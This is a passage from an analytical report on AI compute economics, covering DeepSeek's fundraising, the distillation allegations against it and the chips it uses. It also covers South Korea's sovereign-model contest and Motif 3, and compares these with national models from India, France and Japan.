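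Liang attributed every difference in talent, models and applications to compute. But in a translated transcript from the consultancy Momentum Works (2026), he also cited a shortage of examples written and checked by experts. He said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on such data, and that progress depended mainly on time rather than on money or chips.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang, said in 2024 that money had never been a problem, but by 2026 it was. High-Flyer had paid for everything until then. DeepSeek now needed funds for larger models and to keep its staff, after losing core researchers to Tencent, ByteDance and others, according to Chinese press reports translated in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026). The first round raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), 20 billion of it from Liang. A second round stalled in July, partly because a leak had angered him, according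 to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). That round closed in October at 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion), according to DoNews (2026), a Chinese site relaying The Information. State investors supplied 27% of it, up from 2% in the first round. DeepSeek had doubled its target partly because Nvidia's best chips kept getting more expensive.

According to Liang, even the first $7.4 billion would not have been enough to build a model as large as the largest American ones. He estimated that the largest models have about 800 billion active parameters, sixteen times as many as V4-Pro. If the cost is calculated the same way as V3's $5.6 million, the final training run for a model that size on V4-Pro's data would cost about $260 million. The rest of the money would go to chips and experiments.

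### What distillation contributed

DeepSeek's critics explain its unusual efficiency by saying that it trained its models on the outputs of American ones. This technique, called distillation, is common, but the critics object to using it on a competitor's model without permission. DeepSeek also distills its own models. It openly used the technique to pass R1's skills to smaller models, and to build V4 it trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and programming, then taught a single model to imitate them all.

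OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek doing this, in breach of its terms of use, but did not publish the evidence. DeepSeek replied that September, in the supplement to its *Nature* paper, that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not included them on purpose.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed just over 150,000 of those exchanges, or about 1%, to DeepSeek and more than 13 million to MiniMax, though some sources, including one of the Council on Foreign Relations essays, attribute the whole total to DeepSeek. DeepSeek used some of its exchanges to have Claude grade answers, which can supply the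 rewards for reinforcement learning. On 23 April, the day before V4 came out, the White House accused Chinese companies of extracting knowledge from American models on an industrial scale. China denied the accusation.

DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude could have improved particular skills in V4, but they are a poor explanation for the whole model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. At the same length per exchange, DeepSeek would have collected a little over 1 billion. Epoch AI also notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into another model. Chris McGuire, one of the Council on Foreign Relations fellows, wrote that distillation saves DeepSeek hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in research, but the exchanges Anthropic counted do not support a sum that large. However, Anthropic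 could count only what it detected on its own service, and neither OpenAI nor the White House has given a comparable figure for DeepSeek.

### Can anything offset a tenfold gap?

In April 2026, Epoch AI asked whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up for the shortfall by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or distilling their models. A method closes the gap only if it helps those labs more than it helps the leaders.

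Epoch AI thinks invention fails this test. Scarcity may push a small laboratory to try risky ideas that save compute, but it also limits the experiments that show whether those ideas work at scale. Junior researchers also earn more at the leading laboratories, around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Reasoning models and the Transformer, the design underlying modern language models, came from companies with plenty of compute.

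Copying does more to help developers who are behind. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months, and several laboratories matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. But a copier still has to work out what the leader did and then train a new model, which might take three months. Meanwhile, the leader keeps improving and can copy others too. Copying has not freed MiniMax and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, from doing research, and both still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

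That leaves distillation, which Epoch AI considers the strongest of the three. It favours the laboratory that is behind and might cut the compute it needs by several times, but the evidence for such savings is thin. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training method. The gains also shrink as the distilled model gets smaller. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. A distilled model may also do well on the tests its makers had in mind and badly on others, and the leading laboratories can choose not to release their best models.

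Epoch AI concluded that the three methods together probably cannot make up for a tenfold gap, though it did not rule this out. DeepSeek's record fits that conclusion, since the company is still months behind despite an advantage of between two and a half and eight times. Two of the three methods also work only while someone else is ahead.

### Training on Nvidia, serving on Huawei

AI companies use chips to train models and to serve them, which means running them to answer users. Training needs enormous amounts of arithmetic and constant communication across the whole cluster. Serving depends more on how fast a chip can read the model from its memory, and separate groups of chips can do it independently. Huawei's chips are much better suited to serving than to training. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimated that one of Nvidia's best chips does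 the work of three to five Huawei Ascend chips in serving but eight to ten in training.

DeepSeek probably trained V4 on Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk attributes the model's lateness partly to an attempt to move training to Huawei chips and to a serious training failure in mid-2025. American officials have said that DeepSeek used smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest on the market at the time. The United States bans their sale in China. The officials have published no proof, and ChinaTalk believed the company was still relying on the older Hoppers. But *DeepSeek-V4*, unlike the V3 report, does not name the training chips, according to McGuire. Liang also told investors that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", according to the leaked remarks quoted in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*.

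The shortage was most visible in serving users. When V4 came out, DeepSeek warned that it could offer only limited access to V4-Pro until Huawei shipped its new Ascend 950 systems in volume later in the year. Huawei allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 chips. Cunningham calculated that they could realistically process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they ran mostly V4-Flash, compared with demand of 3 to 10 trillion from business customers and developers.

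Demand then outgrew such estimates. Yicai's Chinese edition reported that weekly use of V4.1-Flash on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, rose from 15.8 trillion tokens in mid-September to 59.2 trillion in mid-November, the most of any model. In November DeepSeek began limiting its free users, and some saw notices giving insufficient computing power as the reason. Yicai's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) describes daily quotas that some people used up in under two hours, a cap of about 40,000 characters per message, and a block on resuming long conversations after a week or less. Developers who paid for access had separate rules.

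Renting chips abroad was one way around the shortage. Lim (2026) reported in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* that on 16 November the United States announced a rule to stop overseas data centres with advanced AI chips from supplying computing power to companies headquartered in China. It is too early to see any effect on DeepSeek's models.

### Working controls or the wrong race

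McGuire read V4 as proof that export controls were working. In April the model was worse than the leading American ones, more expensive than its Chinese rivals, and so scarce that, he argued, its price was irrelevant. He thought the American lead would grow from months to years if Washington closed the remaining loopholes.

The shortage is strong evidence for part of this, because DeepSeek had money, customers and a working model and still could not get enough chips. The lag is weaker evidence, because it was about as long in April 2026 as when V3 came out. By April 2026, the ban on the H800, the chip used to train V3, had been in force for two and a half years. McGuire could argue that smuggled chips and distillation made up the shortfall, and he may be right. But he could then explain a short lag by leaks in the controls and a long one by their success, so the lag alone cannot test his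 view.

His colleague Michael Horowitz argued that countries and companies gain from AI by using it widely, so a cheap, open model that is good enough can matter more than the best one, especially in poorer countries. DeepSeek's prices give this some support, though less than the headlines suggest. CAISI found that V4-Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests, with differences across all seven ranging from 53% less to 41% more. In July, Artificial Analysis put the updated V4-Flash's cost per task about 60% below that of a comparable OpenAI model.

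Brand and Lambert cite outside estimates that DeepSeek earns a gross margin of up to 90% on the tokens it sells. At that margin, it would not need the government subsidies that McGuire suspected were helping to keep its prices down. McGuire also overlooks the open weights when he argues that a model in short supply has no meaningful price. Any company with suitable chips can serve V4.1-Flash, so the shortage limits DeepSeek's own app more than the use of its models abroad.

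## 2025 and 2026: other countries build their own models

DeepSeek had a hedge fund's chips and engineers before it trained its first model, so its record doesn't show what a country without them could do. South Korea has come closest to testing that. In June 2025 its government launched a contest to produce a sovereign model, one that Korean organisations can train, change and run without a foreign lab. The model was meant to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

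### The Korean contest

Fifteen consortia applied, and in August 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, the games company NC's AI arm, and the start-up Upstage. The ministry would eliminate teams about every six months and pass their resources to the remaining teams, until two were left at the end of 2026. The SemiAnalysis report *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) puts the whole budget at about $350 million. For the first round the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 H100s from SK Telecom and Naver and divided them among the other three teams. It also spent about $45 million on data, mostly Korean books, news articles and broadcasts.

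Each model could earn 40 points for benchmark results, 35 from expert reviewers and 25 from people who tried it out. The teams also had to train their models from scratch. Naver, one of the strongest entrants, had used separate networks called encoders, taken from Alibaba's Qwen models, to turn images and sound into a form its language model could process. The encoders' licence allowed this, but the ministry disqualified Naver in January 2026 because the company had not reset their weights (trained parameters) and retrained them on its own data, as The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* reported. The ministry also eliminated NC AI, which finished last on points.

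According to Kan and colleagues, the government decided only after the teams had submitted their models that foreign designs were acceptable and foreign weights were not. Under that rule, a team could use everything DeepSeek had published about how to build V3, as long as it trained the model itself.

The ministry then held an extra competition to replace Naver. Motif Technologies, which had spun out of a Korean software company a year earlier, won the place in February 2026.

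### Motif 3

Motif had fewer than 30 people and had raised $17 million. It had 768 Nvidia B200s, the number of chips the ministry was supplying to each team in that round, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026). In July it released the weights of Motif 3, a mixture of experts with 314 billion parameters. It uses 13.2 billion of them for each token and learned from 12.5 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb gives:

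6 × 13.2 billion × 12.5 trillion ≈ 9.9 × 10^23 operations

That is less than a third of what V3 took. If Motif kept its chips as busy as DeepSeek kept its H800s, the run lasted about three weeks.

Kan and colleagues estimated that all the computing for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million at current prices. The estimate is plausible, since 768 chips running from February to July at $4.50 an hour each would cost about that much. On these numbers, the main run accounts for about a ninth of the total, and Motif needed the rest for trial runs on smaller models, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The $15 million doesn't include salaries or the data that the state bought for all the teams.

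It also doesn't include what other companies gave away. *Motif 3* (Motif Technologies, 2026), the model's technical report, lists what the company took from others. About 70% of the training text came from Nemotron, a collection that Nvidia publishes for anyone to use. The attention mechanism combines Motif's own work with DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, and in small-scale trials it reached the same error as DeepSeek's version with 9.2% fewer tokens. Motif also used V3's technique of training a model to predict several tokens at once, and DeepSeek's published code for 8-bit arithmetic and for moving data between experts. Another component came from Qwen. The Diplomat's prediction that middle powers would use DeepSeek's training strategies was right in this case.

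The only distillation Motif describes is internal. It trained seven specialist versions of Motif 3 and combined their skills in one model, much as DeepSeek had done with V4. But most of its fine-tuning examples also came from Nvidia's collections, and one of the papers Motif cites for them describes its own method as distillation. Motif 3 has therefore probably learned indirectly from other companies' models. This is legal and cheap, but it depends on companies such as Nvidia continuing to publish the data.

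### How far behind the frontier?

On 13 August 2026 Artificial Analysis gave Motif 3 a score of 47 on its Intelligence Index, ten points more than Upstage's model. SK Telecom's scored 35 and LG's 31. The leaders were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with 63, Claude Fable 5 with 62 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with 61. The ratio is:

47 / 63 ≈ 75%, or 47 / 61 ≈ 77%

Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reported that a team needed a score above 57 to meet the 95% goal, but 95% of these scores is 58 to 60. The figure of 57 may come from an earlier version of the index, on which Fable 5 scored 60. Motif 3 missed the goal under either threshold. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the new Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66, which lowered Motif 3's ratio to 71%.

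A percentage of index points is a poor measure of how much worse a model is, so it is more useful to estimate when the best models were at Motif 3's level. The estimate is rough because the index changes over time. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 with 51. The next version lowered the top scores by about five points (Fable 5 went from 64.9 to 60), and by August they had risen by two. With the same adjustments, GPT-5.2 would score about 48, one point more than Motif 3. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so Motif 3 was about eight months behind.

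Tests by the US government's CAISI suggest a longer delay. CAISI found DeepSeek's V4-Pro level with GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. V4-Pro scored 44 on the index in Artificial Analysis's June results, slightly below Motif 3's later score. If Motif 3 would have done about as well as V4-Pro on CAISI's tests, it was a year behind, which is still near-frontier, but only just.

Motif did remarkably well for its size. Its 768 chips can do the work of about 1,700 H100s, while the leading laboratories had at least 100,000 each in early 2025, roughly sixty times as many. By the calculation used for DeepSeek, a sixtyfold gap would mean a delay of about three years. Motif's skill partly explains why it was less far behind than that. The free data, code and designs probably explain more, because a firm of 30 people could hardly have produced them in six months.

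Motif 3's score of 47 may also overstate its ability. Motif trained one of its specialist models to decline questions it couldn't answer, giving it a third of a point for declining and nothing for a wrong answer. The index includes a test of factual reliability, on which Motif 3 answered fewer questions correctly than V4-Pro (30% against 43%) but was far less likely to make up an answer. Declining to answer when unsure is useful, but it is also an easy way to gain points. In Motif's own comparison, Motif 3 beat V4-Pro at operating a computer through a command line, 74.9 to 64.0, but lost on scientific programming, 40.6 to 50.0.

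Motif 3 came last in both the contest's user trials and its expert review, and on 18 August the ministry eliminated it. Kan and colleagues called the decision baffling. The testers knew which company had made each model, which could have favoured the famous ones, and the experts graded matters such as "future plans" and "ecosystem impact". The scoring also compressed Motif's lead, because the index counted for only 25 of the 40 benchmark points and only 4 points separated first place from last in that category, against 5 in the user trials. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif filed an objection, but in October the contest was continuing with the other three teams.

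### A model for every country, or a gap too wide?

Kan and colleagues drew the same lesson from Motif 3 that many people had drawn from V3. They wrote that a tiny company had trained the best open-weight model outside China, ahead of models from Nvidia and the American start-up Thinking Machines, for a sum "obviously well within budget for every major nation state".

The sum is within budget, but the same scores show that the result is of little use to someone who just wants a good model. In the week Motif 3 was eliminated, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, with only 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on the index, as Willison noted. Any government could download it for free and run it on far fewer chips. South Korea's money bought a team that could build the next model, but the country then stopped funding that team.

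The ministry concluded from the same results that the gap was widening. When it announced them, Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said there was growing agreement that the contest should be replaced by something that could produce a model comparable to the leading ones. The ministry was considering whether to concentrate its chips on a single developer. It had just promised each remaining team 1,000 B200s at a rental cost of about 40 billion won ($30 million), according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match*.

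In October the ministry decided to do both. The contest will continue, with two winners now due in February 2027, but its focus will shift to models for particular industries. The government also plans a separate project with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public investment, ten times the contest's whole budget. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reported that 3.9 trillion won of this would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and the rest for training data. Private investors would have to match the public money. Stan (2026), in *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*, reported that President Lee Jae Myung put the 4.7 trillion won in his budget proposal for 2027. Work is to begin in March.

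In an interview session transcribed by 안 (2026) in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*, Ryu called it unrealistic to aim to compete on equal terms with American companies. He thought a model close to China's best was possible, but not with only 1,000 chips per team.

In index points, the target has hardly changed since 2025, although this sounds like a retreat. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 57 when the leader, Opus 5, had 61. That is 93% of the leader's score. Yet the ministry's estimate of the public cost has risen from $350 million to $3.5 billion. With matching private money, the project would have about $7 billion, almost as much as DeepSeek raised in its first round. Liang Wenfeng reportedly told investors that even that round would not pay for a model as large as the largest American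 ones.

In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), two Korean academics doubted the plan. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expected companies and public bodies to abandon the contest's models as soon as a better Korean one appeared. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University pointed out that the contest had also begun as an attempt to build a frontier model, and that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". Choi's objection applies to the new project too, which will start seven months after Motif 3 fell short. Its chips will have to compete with whatever the leaders have installed by then.

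South Korea is also unusually well equipped for a middle power. Samsung and SK Hynix make memory for AI chips, and in July 2026 the country announced $919 billion of investment in data centres, with 8.4 gigawatts of capacity due by 2029. Kan and colleagues expect Korean companies to sell much of that capacity to American laboratories, but the government could use some of it for a national model, an option few other countries have.

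### India, Europe and Japan

No other middle power has done as well as South Korea. In late August Artificial Analysis placed it a clear third behind the United States and China, and Kim (2026) reported that two Korean companies, Motif and Upstage, had the highest-scoring models from outside those two countries. The best French, Indian and Japanese models therefore scored no more than Upstage's 37.

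| Model | Chips | Origin of the base model | Country's best index score, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 (South Korea, July 2026) | 768 B200s | Trained from scratch | 47 |
| Mistral Large 3 (France, December 2025) | 3,000 H200s | Trained from scratch | 37 at most |
| Sarvam 105B (India, February 2026) | 4,096 H100s allotted by the state | Trained from scratch | 37 at most |
| Rakuten AI 3.0 (Japan, March 2026) | Not known | Reportedly DeepSeek-V3 | 37 at most |

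India's minister promised in January 2025 that home-built models would take ten months at most. The national programme, the IndiaAI Mission, gave its largest allotment of chips to the Bengaluru start-up Sarvam. Sarvam's first release while in the programme, in May 2025, was an open-weight Mistral model that it had trained further. It released its own large models in February 2026, about a year after the minister's promise.

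Mistral had far more money than Motif. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, in a round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, and trained Mistral Large 3 on several times as many chips as Motif had. These advantages evidently didn't guarantee a better model, though Mistral Large 3 was seven months older, a long time in this field.

Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer, has made the most direct use of DeepSeek's work. It presented Rakuten AI 3.0 as a large Japanese model, but users soon reported that the model's configuration file named DeepSeek-V3's design. Adapting an open-weight model is a sensible way to get a model that is good at Japanese at low cost. But Rakuten's model would have failed the Korean rule, and it is not evidence that Japan can train such a model itself.

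### When is a national model worth building?

If a free Chinese model beats anything a middle power has trained, the case for building a domestic model has to rest on something other than performance. One reason to build is that the United States can cut off access to American models, as it did in June 2026. Anthropic had extended access to Mythos, its most capable model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, the more limited public version. The government also barred OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6. It later lifted both restrictions. Park (2026), in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*, reported that fears about access had accelerated Seoul's efforts to control the systems that defend its critical infrastructure.

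A country that loses access to American models can still download an open-weight one, so how much it loses depends on how much better the American models are. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, calls this difference the "frontier premium", though the term also covers cheap alternatives that are not open. The analysis combines the premium with the speed of progress at the frontier to describe four possible futures, each requiring a different strategy.

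The worst of these for a middle power is probably Chokepoint World, where progress is fast and the premium is large. The leading laboratories learn to block distillation and keep their methods secret, American chip controls remain effective, and Washington is able to ration the best models and has reason to. Building a national model would help little, because the country would lack the chips and could no longer copy the leaders. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that some countries would do better to control something the United States needs, and South Korea's memory chips are an obvious candidate.

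A small premium weakens the case for building in a different way. When Kimi K3 was four points behind Opus 5, a government could have had most of the frontier's performance without training anything. Motif 3 was far behind both. Training a national model then makes sense mainly as insurance in case new open models stop being released. Kan and colleagues think this is a real danger. Moonshot already requires any company that earns more than $20 million a year from selling access to models to negotiate a separate agreement before it offers Kimi K3, and laboratories that publish their weights today may stop. At $15 million for a model like Motif 3, the insurance is cheap. But it protects a country only if the team stays together and keeps training new models, and it would lose part of its value if the open designs and data that made Motif 3 so cheap were no longer available.

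Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can keep meaningful control over their technology. If four countries with equal resources trained one model instead of four, it would have four times the compute, equivalent to about a year of progress at the rate Amodei estimated. That would turn a model that is 20 months behind into a near-frontier one, but it would not bring the group level with the leaders. The members would first have to agree on whose engineers, data centres and languages came first, and South Korea found it hard to choose between even its own five teams.
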